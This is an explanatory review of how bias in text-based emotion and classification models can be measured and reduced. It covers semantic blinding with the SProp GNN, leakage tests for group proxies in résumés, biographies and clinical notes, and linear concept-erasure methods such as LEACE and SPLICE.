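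Two pairs of sentences are too few to show how often this error occurs in ordinary text, but it could distort comparisons between groups. If one party's politicians deny accusations more often than another's, their posts will contain more negations, and the model may rate those posts as more negative regardless of what they mean.

### How much accuracy the model loses

The simplest way to predict emotion from word scores is to average the scores of all the words in a text, but this ignores negation. VADER handles negation with hand-written rules. EmoAtlas combines emotion lexicons with a grammatical analysis by spaCy, but it also relies on fixed rules. The SProp GNN instead learns from labelled texts how to combine the scores.

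Plisiecki compared the methods on EmoBank and on the Polish political texts. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the annotators' average ratings of texts held back from training.

| | Average of word scores | VADER | SProp GNN | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank, valence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| EmoBank, arousal | 0.25 | – | 0.45 | 0.48 |
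| Polish texts, valence | 0.57 | – | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Polish texts, arousal | 0.33 | – | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On every measure, the SProp GNN did better than the lexicon methods and worse than the transformer. For valence, it closed about half of the gap between averaging word scores and using the transformer. The loss in accuracy is still large. In the Polish texts, the transformer's predictions account for 77% of the variation in valence ratings (the squared correlation), compared with 52% for the SProp GNN. Part of the transformer's lead may come from reproducing the annotators' bias, since the same people labelled the test texts.

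The averages in the first column use the same word-level models as the SProp GNN, so the improvement comes from how the network uses the scores. Grammar doesn't explain all of it, because the SProp GNN also learned from thousands of labelled texts, while the averaging method used none. Training a network on the word scores without the grammatical links would have separated the effect of grammar from that of training.

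Much of the lost accuracy probably comes from meanings that neither a word's score nor its grammar captures. For example, "Unemployment fell" is good news and "Unemployment grew" is bad news, but the sentences have the same structure, so the model can distinguish them only by the scores of "fell" and "grew". If people rate "grew" as more pleasant than "fell", the model may rate the bad news as more positive than the good news.

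#### Why a 5.7-point loss is really a 17-point loss

The third comparison used GoEmotions, the Reddit comments with emotion labels. Plisiecki kept only comments with one of six labels: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. Precision is the share of a model's labels for an emotion that are correct. Recall is the share of comments expressing that emotion that the model finds. These are the averages over the six emotions:

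| | EmoAtlas | SProp GNN | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.3% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Precision | 55.8% | 65.6% | 82.6% |
| Recall | 37.2% | 61.5% | 82.3% |

The SProp GNN scored 5.70 percentage points lower than the transformer on accuracy, 17.05 lower on precision and 20.81 lower on recall. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* describes the accuracy gap as a slight decrease in performance and suggests it may be acceptable where fairness matters more.

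But this is one-against-the-rest accuracy, which makes the loss look much smaller than it is. It treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. If a model labels an angry comment as sad, it gets the questions about anger and sadness wrong, but it still gets credit for correctly answering "no" to disgust, fear, joy and surprise. Every mislabelled comment therefore counts as two errors out of six. If e is the share of comments that a model mislabels, then

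average one-against-the-rest error = 2e / 6 = e / 3

The average error was 11.0% for the SProp GNN and 5.3% for the transformer. Multiplying these by three gives the share of comments each model mislabelled, about 33% and 16%. So the SProp GNN chose the right emotion for 67% of the comments and the transformer for 84%, a difference of 17 points.

Accuracy can be misleading for a rare emotion such as disgust. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 11% of the test comments expressed disgust, so a model that never predicted it would be right about 89% of the time. The SProp GNN's accuracy for disgust was 88.9%, but it found only 35.1% of the comments that expressed disgust, while the transformer found 63.0%.

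| | Share of comments (estimate) | Accuracy, SProp GNN | Recall, SProp GNN | Recall, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 33% | 80.0% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Joy | 17% | 92.2% | 77.8% | 90.7% |
| Sadness | 14% | 88.9% | 48.9% | 80.2% |
| Surprise | 14% | 90.7% | 65.1% | 86.4% |
| Disgust | 11% | 88.9% | 35.1% | 63.0% |
| Fear | 11% | 93.2% | 59.6% | 85.6% |

The model came closest to the transformer on anger, the most common emotion, partly because it overused that label. Its precision for anger was only 65.9%, so about a third of the comments it labelled angry expressed something else. A researcher using it to compare anger and sadness in two groups would overestimate anger and miss half of the sadness.

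The lead over EmoAtlas is also smaller than it first appeared. The thesis put EmoAtlas 20.73 points behind the transformer on accuracy, but it used results that EmoAtlas's developers had obtained on a broader set of comments. The later journal article puts the gap at 10.35 points. EmoAtlas, with a recall of 55%, is better than the SProp GNN at finding sadness.

### Did the political bias disappear?

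Plisiecki repeated the Polish audit with the SProp GNN, using the same 22 politicians and regression of valence on party and gender. The table compares the results with those for the original transformer. Standard errors are in brackets, and the party gap is between Koalicja Obywatelska and the ruling coalition.

| | Bare names | Neutral sentences | Political sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, transformer | 66.5% | 52.0% | 66.2% |
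| Variance explained, SProp GNN | 7.7% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Permutation p-value, SProp GNN | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.793 |
| Party gap, transformer | 5.83 (1.31) | 3.71 (1.80) | 2.30 (0.51) |
| Party gap, SProp GNN | 0.93 (3.66) | 0.18 (1.39) | 0.60 (0.94) |
| Being a woman, transformer | 9.77 (3.48) | 10.10 (4.80) | 1.88 (1.37) |
| Being a woman, SProp GNN | 8.10 (9.74) | 3.19 (3.71) | 2.11 (2.52) |
| Residual spread, transformer | 3.38 | 5.21 | 1.29 |
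| Residual spread, SProp GNN | 6.69 | 2.75 | 1.70 |

(The text of the article assigns some of the transformer's coefficients to the wrong kind of stimulus, for example 5.83 to neutral sentences. Its table agrees with the original audit by Plisiecki and colleagues.)

Party and gender explained less of the variance in the SProp GNN's scores than the roughly 24% expected by chance, and none of their effects was statistically significant. The title of Plisiecki's 2024 preprint used the word "eradicating" for what the model does to social biases, but the journal version of May 2026 changed this to "reducing", which the evidence supports better.

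But the small sample limits what a non-significant result can show. The clearest example is the effect of gender on scores for bare names, since the sample includes only two women. The SProp GNN scored women's names 8.10 points higher than men's, almost as large a gap as the transformer's 9.77. The difference is no longer significant because the standard error rose from 3.48 to 9.74. The 95% interval runs from about −13 to 29 points, so the result is compatible with no bias, the transformer's bias or almost three times that bias.

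*Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* says that this result "could be a type 2 error", meaning the test missed a real effect. It still describes the remaining patterns as most likely spurious, because the regressions explained so little and some effects changed direction. For example, the left-wing Nowa Lewica scored 3.03 points above the ruling coalition in the transformer and 3.75 below it in the SProp GNN. But with standard errors this large, a change of direction is no more informative than a non-significant result.

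The results for neutral sentences are more convincing. The standard errors are smaller, and for all four opposition groups the 95% interval for the SProp GNN's party effect excludes the transformer's estimate. For Trzecia Droga, the transformer's effect was 9.09 points, while the SProp GNN's was 1.44, with the interval's upper limit at about 6.8. For bare names and political sentences, every interval includes the transformer's estimate.

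#### Two tests that measure the same thing

A non-significant result can't show that bias has fallen, so Plisiecki added two tests that compare the models directly. Both tests use all 66 scores, three for each politician. They measure the same quantity, although the article presents them as complementary.

Let B be the transformer's bias for a politician, estimated from party and gender. Let b be the slope when the SProp GNN's scores are regressed on B, controlling for the type of stimulus. A slope of 1 means the SProp GNN has the same bias as the transformer, and a slope of 0 means none of that bias remains.

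The first of these tests subtracts B from the SProp GNN's scores and regresses the result on B. Subtracting B lowers the slope by exactly 1:

slope of (SProp score − B) on B = b − 1

The other test regresses the difference between the two models' scores on B. The transformer's own scores have a slope of exactly 1 on B, because B comes from a regression fitted to those scores. Therefore

slope of (transformer score − SProp score) on B = 1 − b

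The published results are −0.78 and 0.78, and both give b = 0.22. The article defines the difference in the opposite order, but the intercept in its table matches the order used here. The agreement between the tests follows from arithmetic, so it adds no evidence.

The best estimate is that about a fifth of the transformer's bias remains. The standard error of b is 0.20, which gives a rough 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.61, so the data are compatible with no remaining bias and also with as much as 60%. This interval is probably too narrow, because three scores for the same politician are not independent. The permutation tests of the hypothesis that the bias was unchanged gave p-values of 0.012 and 0.028. So there is good evidence that blinding reduced the bias, but not that it removed all of it.

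Plisiecki argues that −0.78 is close enough to −1 to suggest no significant remaining bias, because errors in estimating the transformer's bias would keep the slope from reaching −1. Those errors should instead push the slope towards −1. If the SProp GNN's scores were unrelated to B, b would average 0 and the slope would average −1, however inaccurate B was. Random error in B pulls b towards 0, which makes the SProp GNN look less biased than it is. Chance could easily explain the gap between −0.78 and −1, but random error in B could not.

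Both tests also detect only the transformer's pattern of bias. If the SProp GNN had a new bias, such as one against the left, b could be zero even though the model was unfair.

#### Simpler alternatives

The comparison was with the original transformer, which had no protection against bias. The pruned transformer is a harder test for the SProp GNN. In political sentences, party and gender explained about 10% of the variance in each model's scores. The gap between Koalicja Obywatelska and the ruling coalition was 1.55 points in the pruned transformer and 0.93 in the SProp GNN for bare names, 0.87 and 0.18 in neutral sentences, and 0.75 and 0.60 in political sentences. The differences between the two models are all smaller than the standard errors, so 22 politicians are too few to show which method removes more bias.

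Another alternative is to train a transformer on texts with the names masked, which would let the model use all the other words. *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* lists the lack of a comparison with debiased transformers as a limitation, and argues in its defence that those methods require the user to specify which bias to remove, whereas blinding doesn't. This is an advantage for someone worried about unknown biases, but it matters less to someone comparing 24 known politicians, who can list their names.

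### Names still enter the model as scores

The SProp GNN receives an emotion score for "Kaczyński" instead of the name itself. When the input is only a politician's name, the grammar is almost the same for everyone, so most of the variation in the output must come from the word-level scores. After accounting for party and gender, the residual spread for bare names was 6.69 points, about twice the transformer's 3.38. The SProp GNN still rated some names much more positively than others, but the differences didn't follow party lines closely enough for the test to detect.

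The name has less influence in a sentence, where it is only one of several words. The residual spread was 2.75 points in neutral sentences, about half the transformer's, and 1.70 points in political ones.

The model that scores names was probably never trained on human ratings of those names. Plisiecki and Sobieszek trained it on ratings of ordinary vocabulary, and it scores other words using what its transformer learned about them in pretraining, including any negative associations. Blinding therefore protects much more against bias in the annotators' labels than against bias from pretraining.

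The word-level model is also less reliable for unlisted words than its correlation of 0.93 suggests. Plisiecki and Sobieszek drew random Polish words that were missing from the database and asked people to rate them. For the 30 words rated on valence, the correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.89. Surnames are even further from the model's training vocabulary. Plisiecki and Sobieszek warn against using predicted scores as explanatory variables in studies of large text collections, because errors for uncommon words can be systematic. The SProp GNN uses these scores as its main input for such studies. Training the graph network may compensate for some general errors in the scores, but it can't correct the score of an individual name.

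Group words enter the model in the same way. If raters find "disabled" less pleasant than "tall", or if the word-level model predicts that they would, the lower score becomes part of the input for every sentence that contains the word. VADER has this problem with disability terms.

#### Inspecting and equalising the scores

*Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* reasonably replies to this objection that anyone can look up a word's score, so a researcher can check the relevant words before using the model and give them equal scores. A transformer has no comparable scores to check, because its associations with a name are spread over millions of parameters.

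Equalising the scores would work well for any words the researcher thought to check. Once "Muslim" and "Christian" have the same scores and the same grammatical role, the model can't tell them apart. But the researcher then needs a list of identity terms, which blinding was supposed to make unnecessary. The method needs this list only to guard against bias in the word scores, since it guards against bias in the training labels without one.

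The list may be unnecessary for names, because the parser already marks proper nouns and a program could give them all the same neutral score. This would cover politicians nobody had thought to list, but it would miss any name the parser failed to recognise. It would not help with "Muslim", "gay" or "women", which the parser treats like other adjectives and nouns. Plisiecki did not test this option.

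#### Word scores and the people who write the texts

Even equal scores for identity terms would not guarantee equal accuracy across groups of writers. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, studied 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag their posts with their own mood. They compared these tags with the output of trained classifiers, large language models and lexicon tools such as VADER. None of these systems received the writer's gender.

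The tools confused positive and negative posts more often when the writer was a man, in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment that the team had planned to test before seeing the results. Human annotators showed a similar gap in a separate dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, misidentifying the writer's emotion in 27.8% of judgements for men and 23.6% for women. Men may express emotion less explicitly, or readers may be worse at recognising how they express it.

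The consequences can be large when a study compares groups with different shares of men and women. If a tool has an error rate of e for women and e + Δ for men, and both feel an emotion equally often, women will appear to express it more often by a factor of

(1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ)

For example, if the tool detects 80% of women's sad posts and 70% of men's, women will seem 14% sadder. Smirnov and colleagues found that this effect exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood they examined, and reached about 50% in the worst cases.

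They did not test the SProp GNN, but it bases its predictions on the same kind of word scores as a lexicon tool. If men use fewer words with strong scores, withholding all other information from the model leaves it with less evidence about their emotions.

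## Checking whether the group can still be inferred

After a developer hides the identity words, proxies in the rest of the text can still carry part of the bias.

### A proxy in numbers

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of texts about two groups, A and B. Annotators labelled 50% of the texts about A negative and 30% of those about B. A model given only the group word will give the two groups average scores of 50% and 30%, a gap of 20 points.

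The developer then masks the group word but leaves another word, perhaps the name of a neighbourhood, which appears in 60% of the texts about A and 10% of those about B. Within each group, texts with this word are negative exactly as often as texts without it. The word is still useful to the model as evidence of the group:

P(A | word) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.857

P(A | no word) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.308

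The best prediction from this word alone mixes the two groups' rates in those proportions:

score with the word = 0.857 × 50% + 0.143 × 30% = 47.1%

score without the word = 0.308 × 50% + 0.692 × 30% = 36.2%

Texts about A contain the word more often, so their average score is 42.75%, compared with 37.25% for B. The difference is 5.5 points, or 27% of the original 20-point gap.

For two groups of equal size, the share of the gap that survives is the squared correlation between the word and the group. If the word appears in a share p of one group's texts and q of the other's, then

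surviving share = (p − q)² / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)]

Several weak proxies can add up. If a second word had the same frequencies as the first and occurred independently of it within each group, a model using both words would have a gap of 9.0 points, or 45% of the original gap.

The effect on a classifier depends on its threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the model flags no texts as negative, because the highest score here is 47.1%. At 40%, it flags every text that contains the word, so it wrongly flags 60% of the non-negative texts about A and 10% of those about B, a subgroup error gap of 50 points. A swap test of the masked group word would show no difference at either threshold.

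### The leakage test

Nobody can list every such word in advance, but a developer can measure how much the remaining text reveals by training a second classifier to predict the group:

1. Mask a set of texts exactly as for the task model, and record the group for each one.
2. Balance the set so that each task label has equal numbers of texts from both groups.
3. Train the group classifier on part of the set and test it on the rest. With two balanced groups, chance is an accuracy of 50% or an AUC of 0.5.
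4. Look at the words it relies on most. If some are identity terms that the mask missed, add them to the list, then train a new classifier and repeat the test.
5. Compare the task model's errors between groups on texts that have the same correct label.

In the numerical example, a classifier that guessed A whenever the neighbourhood appeared would be right 75% of the time.

Balancing matters because the label can reveal the group. If texts about A are more often negative, any sign of negative sentiment is also weak evidence for A. Keeping related texts, such as several versions of one résumé, on the same side of the train-test split also helps, because otherwise the classifier may recognise the document instead of the group.

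A simple classifier can miss some of the information about group identity that remains in a text. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, matched 174,000 men's résumés from US technology firms with women's résumés showing similar skills, education and experience. They removed names, gendered words and hobbies. A classifier based on word frequencies still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and a transformer reached 0.82.

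Their next experiment shows why the fourth step calls for a new classifier. They deleted up to 40,000 of the transformer's most predictive words, and its AUC fell to 0.54. But they tested the same transformer, which had learned to rely on those words. A classifier trained on the stripped résumés might have used other clues, so the résumés probably still revealed more about the group than an AUC of 0.54 suggests.

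Developers without group labels can sometimes estimate them. In *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, Wang and Singh (2023) compared three programs that infer gender from Twitter accounts. The best was right about 80% of the time, which would be enough to detect a large leak of gender information but would make a small one harder to detect.

### Why leakage does not prove bias

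The group classifier uses anything that reveals the group, while the task model uses a word only if it helps to predict the task label. If annotators had labelled 40% of the texts in each group negative, the neighbourhood would still reveal the group just as well, but it would not help the sentiment model predict the label.

The absence of leakage is more informative. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) proves that, under its assumptions, a classifier with no leakage satisfies three standard definitions of fairness. It adds that achieving zero leakage is "far from trivial".

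Zero leakage may not be desirable. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note that features a model legitimately needs can also correlate with the group, as symptoms do when a disease is more common in one sex. Their evidence comes from tables and chest X-rays, but the mathematics also applies to text. If a model gives the negative label equally often to both groups, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates of that label. In the numerical example, that is 20 percentage points if the annotators' labels are correct. If the labels reflect the annotators' dislike of group A, the predictions counted as errors may be correcting biased labels.

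A developer can test whether a model uses a proxy by swapping only the proxy. *Small Changes, Big Impact* did this with 100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models identified the ethnicity with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect.

Eighteen models then chose between each altered résumé and the original. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average, a fairly small gap given that the group could be inferred almost perfectly. Ethnicity still affected the choices. When the résumés differed only in the language listed, the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models tested, although none of the jobs explicitly required a language. *Small Changes, Big Impact* acknowledges that some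 of the other additions, such as a robotics club, could also suggest useful skills.

### Biographies without gender words

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale leakage test on text. They collected the nearly 400,000 online biographies that Chen, Ji and Evans later used, and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence.

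With the gender words left in, a classifier based on which words appeared recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. In most occupations, the classifier was more likely to miss members of the less common gender.

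De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and eleven words, including "she", "his" and "Mr". To test whether gender could still be inferred, they drew a sample with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. A word-based classifier still predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%. Because the sample was balanced, neither could have done so by recognising the occupation.

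Deleting the words narrowed the gaps between men and women and left the occupation classifiers' accuracy roughly the same. But the gaps still correlated with the gender balance of each occupation. Across the types of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

The words that best revealed gender after the deletion were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Most of these are identity terms that were not on the short list, so a longer list would have removed some of the leakage. After the other gender words were deleted, the neural network also gave "women" more weight when predicting occupations.

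#### Changing the embeddings instead

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) used the same biographies and a longer list of gender words. They compared deleting the words with changing the model's word embeddings.

Pairs such as "he" and "she" define a gender direction in the embeddings. The standard method removes this direction from neutral words such as "nurse" but keeps it in gendered words. The strong version removes it from every word and also gives the two words in each listed pair the same embedding. The embedding then indicates that a pronoun is present, but not whether it is "he" or "she".

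| | Occupation accuracy | Average gap in true positive rate | Accuracy of gender prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| Gender words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Standard change | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Strong change | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The standard method made the gap wider. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, inconsistent gender associations had partly masked the signal from words like "she". Removing those associations made the signal clearer. The strong method narrowed the gap as much as deletion did and barely reduced accuracy, probably because it kept the rest of each word's meaning.

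Prost and colleagues predicted gender from the occupation model's internal representation of each biography, which also contains information about the occupation. In the full set of biographies, guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right about 63% of the time. Occupation may therefore explain much of the remaining 66% or 68% accuracy in predicting gender.

### German résumés written by language models

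A language model can also introduce clues to a person's group while writing the text. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and combined each with 40 names, split evenly between men's and women's names and between German and Turkish ones. Each language model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for every combination. Since the profiles were the same for every name, any systematic difference in the text had to come from the name.

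The team then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles: "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) became a single combined form. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the edited résumés to predict the gender or ethnicity of the deleted name. The table gives averages over 30 random splits. Each split kept all the résumés from one profile together.

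| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender: accuracy | Gender: AUC | Ethnicity: accuracy | Ethnicity: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 52.1% | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 63.6% | 0.683 | 50.0% | 0.499 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 50.0% | 0.503 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 68.7% | 0.686 | 56.6% | 0.579 |

(The Qwen results are for one of two settings that control how varied the model's wording is. The other setting gave slightly lower scores for gender.)

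The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", which means a specialist of any gender. In the résumés by GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and the 8B Qwen model, the classifier treated it as a sign of a woman's name in all 30 runs. The neutralising program had merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", the male and female words for a specialist, into one form. That form was still more common in GPT-4o-mini's résumés for men, apparently because those for many of the women used "Fachkraft" instead. Gemini's résumés for men more often contained "Profi".

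The leak may be fairly easy to reduce. The classifier needed only about five words on average for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and seven for Gemini's, so merging a few near-synonyms might remove much of the leak. Leininger and colleagues did not test this. They suggest leaving the name out of the prompt, which is simpler, since a name the model never receives cannot affect its wording.

The near-chance results for ethnicity are weaker evidence, because a classifier that uses only a few individual words could miss differences in phrasing that a transformer would find. The study also measured only leakage. Leininger and colleagues call leakage a prerequisite for bias and not evidence of discrimination, because they did not test whether a screening program would score "Fachkraft" and "Profi" differently.

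### Race in clinical notes

In hospital records, the clues to a patient's race come from what staff write about the patient. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, studied nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York. They deleted explicit references to race and, from the New York notes, the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that served as proxies for it. Their best classifier still predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York.

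Some of the clues to race were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common among Black patients. Other clues may reflect differences in care or attitude. The words "bruising" and "reddened" suggested that a patient was White, possibly because nurses are more likely to miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients had a husband mentioned in their notes. Adding "Loving and caring" to a note about one patient's family changed a language model's prediction of the patient's race from Black to White.

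A longer list of words would not have solved the problem. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the AUC in Boston from 0.83 to 0.73, which is still well above chance. A developer would also have to decide whether to delete "asthma", which a medical model may need.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This suggests that a human reviewer would not notice the leak, but it doesn't show that the classifier is much better than physicians on the same material, because the researchers chose four notes that the model got right, four it got wrong and two it was unsure about. The best classifier also read all of a patient's notes together, while the physicians saw single notes.

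#### From leakage to biased recommendations

Adam and colleagues then simulated what a treatment model would learn from such notes. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients and randomly assigned half of them an imaginary condition that needed treatment. In one version, 80% of the White patients with the condition received treatment but only 70% of the Black patients did. They trained a model on these decisions, using the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition as inputs.

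The model recommended treatment to Black patients about 3 percentage points less often. When the gap in the training decisions was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10. About a third of the bias remained, close to the 27% in the numerical example, where the mechanism is the same. Because the condition was random, the notes contained no medical reason to treat the two groups differently, and the model could reproduce the bias only by picking up clues to race.

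### Dialect and writing style

An author's choice of words can reveal their group even when the text is about something else. In the résumés that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, the adverbs that best predicted a man included "personally" and "aggressively", while "diligently" and "collaboratively" predicted a woman. People use these words to present their work, and no list of identity terms would include them.

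Dialect is a stronger signal, and language models can treat it very differently from an explicit mention of race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments by Hofmann and others in which models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race, but judged writers negatively when only their dialect implied their race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models trained with human feedback.

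That training may have made the models respond more cautiously to the words "Black" and "African American" without changing how they respond to the dialect. It may also have made the dialect bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research which found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language.

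Masking would do little against this bias, because the word it hides is not the one causing the negative judgement. If the explicit mention makes the model's judgements more cautious, removing it could make the outcome worse, although these experiments did not test masking.

The problem extends beyond American dialects and older models. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested judgements about housing in four varieties of English: Standard American, African American, Nigerian Standard and Nigerian Pidgin. They found hidden bias related to both the race a variety suggests and the variety's prestige. They warn that an audit of only a model's generated text is likely to miss this bias.

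A swap test can detect dialect bias if the researcher rewrites the whole text in another dialect without changing its meaning. The rewriting needs fluent speakers, and a paraphrase within the same dialect can serve as the control.

### Does hiding only some of the information still help?

Imperfect masking may still reduce bias. A model that can guess the group 68% of the time should be less able to discriminate than one that can guess it 86% of the time. The biographies support this. Deleting gender words narrowed the average gap in Prost and colleagues' experiment by 23%, from 9.1 to 7.0 points.

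That is a real improvement, but smaller than the fall in leakage might suggest. Most of the gender information beyond what the occupation itself reveals was gone, but more than three quarters of the gap remained. Some of the remaining gap may have had nothing to do with recognising gender. For example, men and women in the same occupation can have different specialities, and a classifier may recognise the less common speciality less reliably.

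Other remedies can narrow the gap more than deleting gender words does, while leaving gender easier to infer. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also predicted occupations from these biographies. They compared deleting gender words with discarding biographies until each occupation had as many men as women. The table shows how closely each occupation's gap followed its share of women, and the sum of the false positive rate gaps across all occupations.

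| Training data | Correlation of gap with share of women | Total gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Gender words deleted | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Men and women balanced | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Deletion removed far more gender information from the model's internal representations, but balancing reduced bias in the predictions more. In a balanced training set, gender no longer helps to predict the occupation, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it. But when Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final layer on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70 for the balanced model, about the same as the 0.71 for the model trained without gender words. Leakage therefore matters more to someone who plans to reuse a model for another task than to someone who uses it only for the task they tested.

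Wang and Singh found a similar benefit from balancing when they predicted gun ownership from the Twitter accounts of 541 survey respondents. Gender was not among the model's inputs. Men in the survey were about 5 percentage points more likely than women to own a gun, but the gap in the model's predictions was 12.7 points. Proxies for gender had apparently exaggerated a real difference, although the sample is too small to be sure. Resampling the training data to weaken the link between gender and ownership reduced the predicted gap to 5 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

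Hiding the group can also increase the harm. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, simulated a hiring model that used each applicant's gender and experience. Women were about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those selected. After the researchers removed gender, women's share of those selected fell to 17%. Suitable women in the simulation tended to have less experience than suitable men, so the model needed gender to interpret experience, as in Kusner and colleagues' example of the red cars.

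The data were invented to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. A text model could fail in the same way if one group expresses the same emotion in milder words and the model no longer has information about the writer's group. The developer can't detect this from a lower leakage score and has to compare the task model's error gap before and after masking.

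## Removing the concept inside the model

No list of words covers all the spelling, grammar and phrasing that can reveal a writer's group. Concept erasure edits the model's internal representation of the text instead. The model converts the text into a vector, or list of numbers (768 in BERT), and its last layer can tell groups apart only by using information in that vector. The developer finds the part of the vector that predicts the group and subtracts it.

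The simplest version uses group averages. The developer collects the vectors of texts from groups A and B, subtracts the overall average from each, and draws a line from B's average to A's. Texts further along this line are more likely to come from A. If u is the direction of the line, scaled to a length of 1, the erased version of a vector x is

x′ = x − (x · u)u

The dot product x · u measures how far x extends in the direction u. After the subtraction, every text has the same position along u.

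### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the four kinds of text are equally common:

| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Group A, negative | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.64, 0.48) |
| Group B, positive | (0.4, −0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Group B, negative | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−0.64, 0.48) |

The average is (0.6, 0.8) for A and (−0.6, −0.8) for B, so u = (0.6, 0.8). For a positive text from A, x · u = 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. Subtracting 1.6u, which is (0.96, 1.28), leaves (0.64, −0.48). Positive texts now have the same vector whichever group they come from, as do negative texts, so no classifier can tell the groups apart.

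But erasure has also reduced the distance between the positive and negative texts from 2 to 1.6, because the sentiment direction, (1, 0), overlaps with the group direction. Erasure multiplies this distance by √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Here c is 0.6, so the factor is 0.8. Erasure would not change the distance if the directions were at right angles (c = 0), but only 31% of it would remain if c were 0.95. Real texts scatter around these points, so a classifier mislabels more of them as the distance shrinks.

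### Keeping the task information

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE that tries to avoid this loss. It multiplies the vectors by a matrix P that meets two conditions:

P · cov(x, group) = 0

P · cov(x, task label) = cov(x, task label)

Here cov(x, group) measures how strongly each number in the vector varies with the group. The first condition removes the group direction, and the second keeps the vector's relationship with the task label. In the example, SPLICE moves each text parallel to u until it reaches the sentiment axis. The new vector is (x₁ − 0.75x₂, 0), which puts positive texts at (1, 0) and negative ones at (−1, 0), so they are still 2 apart.

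This doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. If the texts scatter equally in both dimensions, SPLICE also stretches the scatter by a factor of 1.25, so the ratio is still 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if the developer retrains the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore help only if the developer uses regularisation or leaves the last layer unchanged, as is usual with large language models.

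The team compared SPLICE with two other methods. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), removes the directions that vary most closely with the group labels. *LEACE* (2023) makes the smallest average squared change that prevents linear classifiers from predicting the group. These classifiers use a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.

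In the first experiment, the classifier identified professors from online biographies. The researchers progressively strengthened the link between being male and being a professor in the training data, retrained the last layer with regularisation, and tested on data without this link. As the link grew stronger, SPLICE increasingly outperformed the other methods, both in overall accuracy and on the job and gender combination with the lowest accuracy.

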